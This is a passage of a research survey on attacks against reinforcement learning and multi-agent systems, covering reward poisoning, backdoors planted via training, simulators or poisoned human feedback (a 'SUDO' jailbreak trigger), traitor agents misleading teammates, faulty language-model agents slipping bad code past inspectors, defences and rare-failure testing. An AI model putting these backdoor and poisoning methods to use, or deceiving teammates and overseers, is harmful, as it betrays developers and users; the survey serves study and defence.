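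Zhang's team also compared fixed attacks, which always change a given reward in the same way, with attacks that adapt to what the agent has learned so far. With a fixed attack, the attacker must wait for the agent to happen to reach the states the attacker cares about. An adaptive attacker can read the agent's table of values and use rewards to steer it there. On a chain of five states, the agent's policy differed from the target at about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps under a fixed attack, and at about 30 under an adaptive one. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, which could change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed attack's limit was 0.2. Adaptive attacks were still much faster when both kinds had the same high limit, but they had no advantage at a limit of 0.1. As the researchers lengthened the chain, the number of steps at which the policy differed from the target grew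 exponentially under the best fixed attack they found, but only linearly under the adaptive attacks.

Few outsiders could read a learner's table of values, but some attacks don't require that access. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm, and proves that this attacker can do nearly as well as one with full knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) use similarly little knowledge to attack neural network agents, corrupting rewards at a small fraction of training steps. They aim only to make the agent perform badly, which is easier than teaching it a chosen policy.

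These attackers still have to alter rewards before they reach the agent. This is most plausible when rewards come from public feedback, such as clicks or ratings. Zhang's team cites Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make offensive remarks shortly after its release. But a user of such a system controls only their own feedback, while in the theory the attacker can usually alter the reward at any step.

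### Backdoors

An agent that performs badly will probably never be deployed. A backdoor avoids this problem for the attacker because the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of the screen. The agent then takes an action the attacker has chosen, whatever the consequences.

TrojDRL, one of the earliest such attacks, inserts the trigger into a few training observations. It sets the reward to 1 if the agent responds with the target action and to −1 otherwise. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed rewards like these can fail. Suppose the target action makes a car crash, which ends the run, while staying in lane leads to future rewards worth 50. Under the trigger, crashing is worth 1 and staying in lane is worth −1 + 50 = 49, so the agent ignores the trigger. Fixed rewards can also spoil normal behaviour, because an agent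 that earns them on the way to a goal may take a longer route to collect more.

SleeperNets waits until a run is over, estimates how much reward followed each step, and cancels it. In a state $s$ with the trigger, the agent receives

$$r = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma \hat V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action $a^+$ and 0 for any other, and $\hat V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. In the driving example, crashing is worth 1 and staying in lane is worth $-50 + 50 = 0$. The attack also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so that the change does not affect the values of normal states. In six tasks, agents trained under SleeperNets took the target action 100% of the time when they observed the trigger, and otherwise earned at least 96.5% of the normal return. A version of TrojDRL that could not force the agent's actions succeeded between 57% and 99.8% of the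 time, and in a racing game it cut the normal return to 27%. SleeperNets needed to alter very little of the training. In a simulated trading task, the share of poisoned steps fell to 0.0006%, because the attack paused whenever the backdoor was already working perfectly.

A reward of −50 is easy to spot in a task where rewards lie between 0 and 1, and many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) therefore requires every attack to keep rewards within the task's natural range. The paper's attack, Q-Incept, looks for recorded steps where the agent's action worked out well. It adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action, so the agent learns from a false record in which the target action led to success.

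| Task | Share of steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 23% | 56% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 54% | 87% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 93% |
| Merging on a highway | 10% | 1% | 2% | 62% |

Q-Incept had little effect on normal performance. When the researchers left out the false actions in the network task, the attack's success rate fell below 5%, so the gain comes mainly from falsifying the recorded actions. Breakout is a weak test because the target action is to do nothing, and doing nothing briefly rarely matters. Merging was the hardest task, probably because a crash ends the run at once and the natural range of rewards contains no negative values that the attack could use to punish the agent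 for ignoring the trigger.

SleeperNets and Q-Incept both require the attacker to have broken into the training computer. This is a strong assumption, and an intruder with that access might simply replace the finished network. *PNAct* (2025) describes a more plausible route, in which a user pays someone else to train a policy or downloads a trained one, so the attacker controls all of training. BackdooRL, an attack on agents that compete against each other, assumes the same control and uses an opponent's behaviour as the trigger. Once the victim is in use, the attacker only has to play against it, as with an adversarial policy, but doesn't have to find a weakness left by honest training because BackdooRL has already planted one.

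### A malicious simulator

Developers also download the simulators their agents train in. Many of these simulators take an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code calculates the reward. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that a simulator's author can plant a backdoor in the agent without observing or changing any rewards.

In the Daze attack, the simulator occasionally adds a trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action and returns the same state without the trigger, so the agent loses nothing. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. Acting at random is bad in almost any task, so the agent learns to respond to the trigger with the target action.

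In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger present at 1% of steps, Daze succeeded between 92% and 99% of the time. In four Atari games, with the trigger at only 0.3% of steps, it succeeded at least 97% of the time. In all seven tasks, average normal performance was at most about 6% below that of an unpoisoned agent. The trigger in the three robot tasks was an extra input that a real robot would not have. But Rathbun's team also trained two agents on depth images, with backdoors that worked 92% and 93% of the time in simulation, and transferred them to physical robots. When the trigger appeared, one drove into another robot at a crossing, and the second turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying.

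Of these backdoors, Daze has the most realistic requirements for an attacker who doesn't train the policy. Developers would still have to adopt the attacker's simulator and miss the backdoor if they inspected the code. The attacker could disguise the random actions as domain randomisation, which developers add to make policies robust.

### Poisoned examples to imitate

Some agents learn by copying demonstrations instead of seeking reward. If the training data contain a situation $n$ times with the right action and $m$ times with the attacker's, a learner that matches the data exactly will choose the attacker's action with probability

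$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

An attacker must therefore poison a large share of the examples to corrupt the learner's behavior in an ordinary situation. If a trigger never occurs in honest data, $n$ is zero, and a few poisoned examples can be enough if the learner picks up the pattern.

An attacker can also exploit gaps in a dataset. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on coverage, which is how well the recorded sequences represent what the learned policy will do. An offline learner can't fill these gaps because it can't try actions for itself.

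Language models also learn from demonstrations when developers fine-tune them on example conversations. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports that Alexander Wan and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 100 poisoned examples, but that it affected only specific behaviours. Rando and Tramèr wanted a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Poisoning only the fine-tuning examples did not achieve this, even when 10% of them were poisoned, because the backdoor did not carry over to new requests.

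### Poisoned human feedback

They succeeded by attacking reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make language models helpful and harmless. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt $p$, and a reward model $r$ learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by lowering the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(r(p, x_{\text{rejected}}) - r(p, x_{\text{chosen}})\bigr)} .$$

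The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is one of the people comparing answers. They write harmful prompts, add the word "SUDO" to the end of each, and choose the more harmful answer.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this with a public dataset and Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 43%, which means it preferred the harmful answer more than half the time. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

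The trained language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or over 2,000, were poisoned. At 4%, the reward model was almost as inaccurate as at 5%, but the language model stayed safe. Accuracy measures only how often the reward model is wrong. More poisoning also makes it favour harmful answers by a wider margin, and gives the language model more training prompts that contain the trigger. With 3% poisoned, the attack worked if the language model trained for twice as long. It also worked if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, though that backdoor carried over poorly to other subjects.

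A single annotator would rarely supply 5% of a large dataset, and Rando and Tramèr think poisoning that much may be impractical. A coordinated group could do it more easily if a developer trained on feedback from the public. However, Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts to train the reward model and the language model. Their experiments also used old comparisons of other models' answers, so the 5% figure may not apply to a modern system that collects new feedback as it trains.

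### Defences and their limits

One defence is to choose a policy that does well under every set of true rewards that could have produced the poisoned ones. Suppose a developer receives the poisoned data from the two-state example, where moving appears to beat staying by exactly 1. The developer knows that an attacker making the smallest possible change would leave this margin. The rewards may be unaltered, or the attacker may have raised those for moving and lowered those for staying by any amount. An agent that always moves could therefore do arbitrarily badly. The best guarantee comes from flipping a coin in each state, which earns 0.5 per step on average in every case because the attacker's increases and decreases cancel out.

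The poisoned learner earns 0 under the original rewards, so flipping a coin is a clear improvement. But if nobody had tampered with the data, flipping a coin would give up half the available reward. The guarantee also depends on knowing the attacker's margin and method. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops defences of this kind. Zhang's team suggests the simpler precaution of designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, because large gaps take larger changes to reverse.

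A developer with a fixed dataset can certify an agent's decisions against poisoning by splitting the data. For example, a fixed rule might divide the records into 50 parts. The developer trains a separate policy on each part, and the agent takes the action that most of the policies choose. A poisoned record can affect only one policy. If 35 policies vote for one action and 15 for another, the attacker must corrupt at least 10 policies to force a tie, so nine poisoned records can't change the decision. Using more parts can raise the number of poisoned records a decision withstands, but it leaves each policy with less data. As with certificates against altered observations, protecting one decision doesn't protect a whole run. The method also fails if a malicious simulator produced all the data, because every part may then contain the backdoor.

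Filters work best against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A rule that rejects rewards outside the natural range would catch the large rewards that SleeperNets often needs, but it wouldn't catch Q-Incept. Other filters try to detect or remove the trigger once the agent is in use. Rathbun and colleagues showed that attackers can design triggers to evade two of these, BIRD and state sanitisation. Both need clean data for comparison, which a developer with a malicious simulator doesn't have. Rathbun and colleagues found no existing defence that applies directly to Daze, and they recommend using simulators whose code developers can inspect.

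Filtering human feedback by content is difficult because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach a model to refuse them. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another compare the answers. A lone attacker could then add the trigger or give the false label, but not both.

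## A compromised member in a cooperative team

Agents trained as a team usually share one reward, and each learns to choose actions that work only if its teammates do their part. An attacker who controls one member can do more damage than the loss of that member's own work, because the others keep relying on its help.

The stag hunt, a standard coordination game, shows the difference. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player version, but two players are enough here. Each hunter chooses between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one hunter's payoffs.

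| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Two hunters who hunt stag together earn 10 each. If one is known to be absent, the other hunts hare and earns 3. If one promises to hunt stag but hunts hare instead, the hunter who trusted the promise earns 0. The broken promise therefore lowers that hunter's payoff by 10, compared with 7 for a known absence.

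Trusting the partner is worthwhile if it has more than a 30% chance of hunting stag. In the four-player version, a stag hunt succeeds only if everyone joins, so each of the three partners has to be about 67% likely to hunt stag.

### Steering one unit in StarCraft

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a team of five StarCraft II units fighting an equal force. The units had trained together with QMIX, which combines the units' estimates of how good their actions are into one estimate for the team. After training, each unit acts on its own observations.

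The attacker uses one unit's network weights to alter that unit's observations. The method works like the director-based attack on single agents, except that the learned part picks the actions that would hurt the whole team most. The attack cut the team's win rate from about 99% to 0%.

Much of this damage may come from leaving four units to fight five. When Lin and colleagues made the same unit act at random, its team won only 3.4% of games. Under the learned attack, the unit hid until its team was almost beaten, then walked towards the enemy and usually died. Occasionally it also lured teammates away, so the attack did more than waste one unit.

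MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, has the same weakness as QMIX. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that attacks cut both algorithms' win rates from 100% to below 15%. Attackers may not need the weights. In two StarCraft scenarios, an observation-only attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did almost as much damage as one with full access. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its attack reduced team reward more than Lin's method did in the same five-unit setup.

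### A traitor that misleads its teammates

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a traitor to push its teammates into bad joint actions. The traitor controls only its own actions and has no access to its teammates' weights. Unlike the neutral bystanders that Peng and colleagues trained, it belongs to the team.

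To measure influence, the attacker trains a network $p$ to predict each teammate's next action $a'_i$ from the state $s$, the teammates' current actions $\mathbf{a}_\nu$ and the traitor's action $a_\alpha$. One possible measure is mutual information, which is how much the traitor's action reduces uncertainty about the teammate's next one:

$$H(a'_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}_\nu) - H(a'_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}_\nu, a_\alpha).$$

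$H$ stands for uncertainty. Li's team argue that this is a poor objective for an attacker, because the traitor can lower the second term by adapting to its teammates. Its actions then help predict the teammates' actions without changing them.

They therefore drop the second term and generalise the first. Their measure averages the teammate's predicted behaviour over the actions the traitor might take, then compares it with a target action $a^\tau_i$:

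$$I_i = -\Bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi_\alpha}\bigl[p(a'_i \mid s, \tilde a, \mathbf{a}_\nu)\bigr] - \mathbf{1}[a^\tau_i] \Bigr\rVert_1 .$$

The last term is a list with 1 for the target action and 0 for every other action. If the teammate takes the target action with probability 0.7, the score is −0.6. Raising the probability to 0.9 improves the score to −0.2.

A second learning agent chooses the targets. It observes the whole state during training and receives the attacker's reward, so it can learn which combinations of mistakes hurt the team most in the long run. The traitor's own reward is the attacker's reward plus a weighted sum of the influence scores.

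This attack did better than four earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, half of them in StarCraft and half with robots whose joints are separate agents. In a battle of 10 marines against 11, the traitor's teammates arrived in two groups and shot at different enemies, so they killed few. The one-way measure mattered on a simulated running robot, where restoring the second term of the mutual information made the attack weaker than the original method of Gleave and colleagues, which has no influence term.

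Li's team also tested the attack on 10 small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. They ran each attack 10 times. Under the older attacks, the traitor drove away and the others gathered as usual. With the new attack, one of the other nine robots left the group to join the traitor. This was a modest success, but the improvement over every older attack was statistically significant.

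### False messages

Some teams exchange messages, which gives an attacker another way to mislead them. For example, if an agent steers by the average of the positions its teammates report, a single extreme report can send it far off course. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that such attacks are harder to trace than bad actions, because the agents whose messages are altered still behave normally.

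Their defence trains each agent to act on a small random selection of $k$ messages. In use, the agent works out an action for every possible selection of that size, then takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous. With $N$ agents, of which $C$ send false messages, the median is protected if more than half of the selections are clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

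In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 15 pairs are clean. These are a majority, so the median action must lie within the range of actions computed from clean pairs. With three false messages, only 10 pairs are clean, and the guarantee fails. It also fails with two false messages if the agent uses groups of three, because only 20 of the 56 groups are clean.

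Larger groups give the agent more information, and in Sun's tests they raised its normal reward. A developer has to give up some of this benefit to tolerate more false messages. The guarantee also covers only the range of actions, and an action halfway between two good ones can be bad. If half the messages recommend passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the median may lead into it.

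Sun's team tested the defence in a food-gathering game and a simulated inventory problem. The defended agent earned about as much with one or two false senders as with none. Undefended agents sometimes did worse under attack than agents that received no messages. Training against two learned attackers didn't help, although the same approach often works against small changes to observations.

### Learning whom to trust

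An agent that expects betrayal may protect itself at the expense of ordinary teamwork. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* with a game in which two agents act together for 100 rounds. The agents succeed by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other.

Suppose a game has 100 rounds and each success is worth one point. An agent that follows a fixed convention scores 100 with a loyal partner but 0 with a traitor who knows the convention. An agent that flips a coin every round averages 50 with either partner, so guarding against a traitor this way gives up half the reward of normal teamwork.

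The agent can do better by remembering what its partner did. If it follows the convention until its partner first breaks it, then flips a coin in every later round, it scores 100 with a loyal partner and averages at least 49.5 with any traitor. Waiting to betray the agent doesn't help a traitor, because the agent keeps scoring until then.

In most tasks, one action doesn't identify a traitor. A StarCraft unit that retreats may be deserting or just badly hurt. Li's team therefore give each agent a network that estimates, from the history $H$ it has observed, the probability that each member is a traitor. They write the possible assignments of loyal and disloyal members as $\theta$, and look for

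$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Bigl[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the traitor's policy. During training, the program randomly assigns traitors and lets them learn to do as much harm as possible. It also tells the estimating network who they were, so that it can learn to recognise them. The traitors get more updates than the loyal agents, as in the two-speed training of simulated robots.

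They prove that, as a run gets longer, this approach eventually does at least as well against the worst traitor as a policy that never updates its initial beliefs. The proof relies on the estimates converging to the truth, which may not happen before a short battle ends.

The approach came close to the best possible reward under attack in the two-agent game, in a food-gathering game and in a StarCraft battle. It did about as well as agents that were told who the traitor was. A version without the estimates made mistakes in StarCraft by trusting the traitor. In one battle, two damaged units retreated when the traitor moved forward, apparently expecting it to cover them, and left a weaker teammate to be killed.

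Without a traitor, the method did about as well as MAPPO, so it did not clearly harm normal teamwork. However, the StarCraft team had four units against three, and this advantage may have hidden a small drop in performance. Li's team also allowed only one traitor per run, and it could not change sides partway through.

### Faulty members in teams of language models

Language model agents now work in teams too, usually by exchanging text. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six such systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. They made one member faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages.

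Linear teams, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost the most, an average of 23.7 points out of 100. Flat teams, whose members all talk to each other, lost 10.5 points. Hierarchical teams, in which one agent oversees others that also talk among themselves, lost 5.5 points. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 9.2% and 12.1% for the two kinds of fault, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

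The comparison may also favour hierarchies because both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming. Performance fell far more on programming than on any other task, by 22.6 points compared with 4.7 for translation.

A hierarchical team also depends heavily on the agent at the top. In experiments by Huang's team, two systems did worse when the agents assigning the work were made faulty than when the agents doing it were. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) likewise describes the coordinator in a centralised team as a single point of failure.

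As one check, Huang's team told every agent to challenge what it receives. As another, the team added an inspector to read and correct all messages. The table shows the scores of a linear programming team.

| | No check | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty member | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

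The two checks together recovered more than 90% of the loss without impairing normal work. But the faulty agent had not adapted to the checks, and nobody attacked the inspector. The inspector could be vulnerable to deception, since all six systems accepted faulty code when it included a comment that the bug had been fixed.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that scores each agent's credibility and gradually gives less weight to members that behave badly. Removing a bad member may not be enough if the team shares a memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that an attacker can poison this memory and use it later, which makes the damage much harder to undo.

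Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language models to settle on a number when no member had a preference for which one. Even without compromised members, the groups did not agree reliably, and larger groups agreed less often. Adding a few compromised members made agreement even less likely, mostly by preventing the group from reaching a decision.

A simple filter from distributed computing theory helped loyal agents agree in a similar game. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), 15 loyal agents, all running a small Llama model, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. With two traitors, the loyal agents agreed in only one of ten trials. When the program discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before showing the agents the rest, they agreed in all ten.

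Even when there were no traitors, the filter, set to guard against six, raised agreement from 60% to 100%. But the traitors tested didn't know about the filter, and they proposed numbers towards the ends of the range, which it removes automatically. Anand and Pappas note that a traitor could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the loyal agents' proposals.

El Mir's team tested whether language models stop trusting a traitor in the four-player stag hunt. One player always announced "stag" and then hunted hare, so no stag hunt could succeed. The loyal agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and still did so 38% of the time in the fifth. They earned an average of 1.5 points per round, half of what hunting hare would have guaranteed. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped choosing stag for good after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 points, while Qwen and Llama mostly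 kept choosing it and earned 0.45.

In another layout, the agents could communicate only through one central member. The loyal agents hunted stag less often there but earned more, between 2.2 and 2.6 points, because hunting hare was the right response. El Mir's team nevertheless interpreted the reduced stag hunting as additional damage from the traitor.

Distrust lowered the success rate when there was no traitor. Groups succeeded in 70% of rounds when the researchers told the agents that everyone could read every message, but in 5% when they told the agents that they could read only their two neighbours' messages. Groups succeeded in every round when the same restriction applied but the instructions mentioned neither it nor the number of players.

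## Searching for rare catastrophic failures

Even when no one is attacking an agent, it can fail in a situation that comes up once in many thousands of runs. Developers want to find such failures before deploying the agent. Many of their methods resemble the attacks in earlier sections because they also train or search for something that makes a fixed agent fail.

### How many runs random testing needs

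An agent that fails with probability $p$ per run gets through $n$ independent runs without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ runs without failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $p$ if

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a failure rate of one in 100,000, this is about 300,000 runs. If one run fails, the developer needs about 474,000 in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 observed failures, which takes 10 million runs.

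Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe a simulated humanoid that learned to stand in fewer than 300,000 runs and then fell about once every 110,000 runs. Random testing would need more runs than training did to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces this cost by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for the difference. If situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

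$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i, \qquad x_i \sim Q,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of a car's trips are on ice, where it crashes once in 1,000 trips, and it never crashes elsewhere. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000. If half of 100,000 test trips are on ice, about 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is still one in 100,000, but it is based on about 50 crashes, while random testing would have produced about one.

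The estimate can be badly wrong if the tester overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose the car is equally dangerous in fog, which also affects 1% of trips, but only one test trip in 100,000 is foggy. The estimate will almost always be half the true rate. About once in 1,000 repetitions of the whole test, a crash in fog with a weight of 1,000 will make it 500 times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over many repetitions up to the true rate.

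*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate regions of failure, where a method that adjusted $Q$ from its own samples missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. To address this, the paper spreads the samples more widely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same risk in estimating how often a language model produces a harmful output, where tests can make failures much more frequent and still give a bad estimate.

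### Learning from weaker versions

To choose $Q$ well, a tester has to know roughly where the agent fails. Uesato's team trained a network $f(x)$ to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions $x$. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used existing runs from earlier in training, when the agent failed often.

To find a failure, the tester draws many random starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest prediction, and repeats. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws starts with probability

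$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)} .$$

The square root gives the most precise estimate because the same start can end in either success or failure. If one start is 100 times as likely to fail as another, the tester should increase its share of the tests by a factor ten times as large. The predictions only have to be right relative to each other, since doubling all of them leaves $Q$ unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of randomly generated tracks. The figures for the first failure are medians over five agents.

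| Runs needed | Car, random | Car, predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find a first failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a humanoid failure took 76 minutes, including 70 to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours with random testing. The savings were smaller for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

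The team also restarted the humanoid from every position from which it had fallen during training. One of the five agents didn't fall from any of these, but it still fell from other positions. Like KataGo with its rings, it had learned to handle the old cases but still had the weakness.

The predictor works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. KataGo did not entirely meet this condition. An early version resisted the cyclic adversary better than later ones, so its games would have been a poor guide to their weakness. Running random tests alongside the predictor means that, even if its predictions are bad, finding a failure takes only about twice as many tests as random testing alone. But random tests of KataGo would seldom have produced a ring of stones.

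### The likeliest path to a collision

Uesato's method chooses only how a run starts. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary that chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at every step, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. It looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure:

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to failure at time } T.$$

The adversary receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, so unlikely disturbances lower its total reward. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed failure. The penalty helps the search because a near miss gets a smaller penalty than a wide one.

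In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled program and couldn't access its internal state, so their tree search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and returned to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

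A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. These percentages are not accident rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then chose the pilots' manoeuvres. In some failures, a pilot first flew hard in the opposite direction to the system's advice.

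A failure involving three aircraft was more informative. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same instruction and flew towards each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The search returned 27,000 flight paths, of which 28 contained such a failure. A search for failures by TCAS alone found 39 in 27,000 paths. These results agree with much larger simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall. The first search also gave the developers specific cases where ACAS X was worse.

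Adaptive stress testing doesn't give a total failure rate, and failures may exist even when it finds none. It does work on more complicated systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search did. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the method's first use on a commercial self-driving truck system, where it found failures that random testing missed. The researchers then grouped similar failures and traced the groups to particular flaws in the truck's perception.

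### Traffic trained to test a car

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned adversary with importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. The surrounding cars in their simulation normally behave like real traffic. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. To weight each run, the method divides the natural probability of the other cars' manoeuvres at each step by the probability of those manoeuvres under the network, then multiplies the ratios from all steps.

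Training such a network is hard because almost nothing that happens on a road affects whether there is a crash. The team therefore removed the non-critical moments from the training data. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

In simulated runs of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and once in 312 in the trained traffic. With the weights applied, the two crash rates agreed. About 91,000 runs in the trained traffic gave an estimate as precise as 190 million runs in natural traffic would. The team also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles. On the highway track, the estimate reached the same precision after 156 runs, compared with a calculated 25 million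 in natural traffic.

One experiment shows why a higher crash rate in testing isn't enough. When the network learned only from traffic it controlled, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the car's true crash rate. The successful version learned from traffic that followed a fixed policy.

### Positions where another team does better

Some failures are unavoidable, and finding them says little about the agent. *MADRID*, a method from Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, therefore searches for situations with high regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy. The best policy is unknown, so the method substitutes a reference policy $\pi_R$ for it. In situation $\theta$, the estimated regret of the tested policy $\pi_T$ is

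$$V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T),$$

where $V^\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is $\pi_A$'s average result against $\pi_B$. This is a lower bound on the true regret, just as a trained opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

The team tested TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated football with 11 players a side. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores one starting position for each combination of ball area and reference policy. The 51 reference policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in programs. The method repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly, and keeps the new position if its regret is higher.

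A reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions found. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly. Each estimate averaged only four short games and the method kept the highest estimates, so luck probably inflated some of them. But the errors are easy to recognise in the recordings.

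### Catching contradictions

In chess, a person often can't tell whether a superhuman program's evaluation is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a program evaluates them very differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, which trains by self-play, at 400 search nodes per position. Its evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

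| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation changes by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

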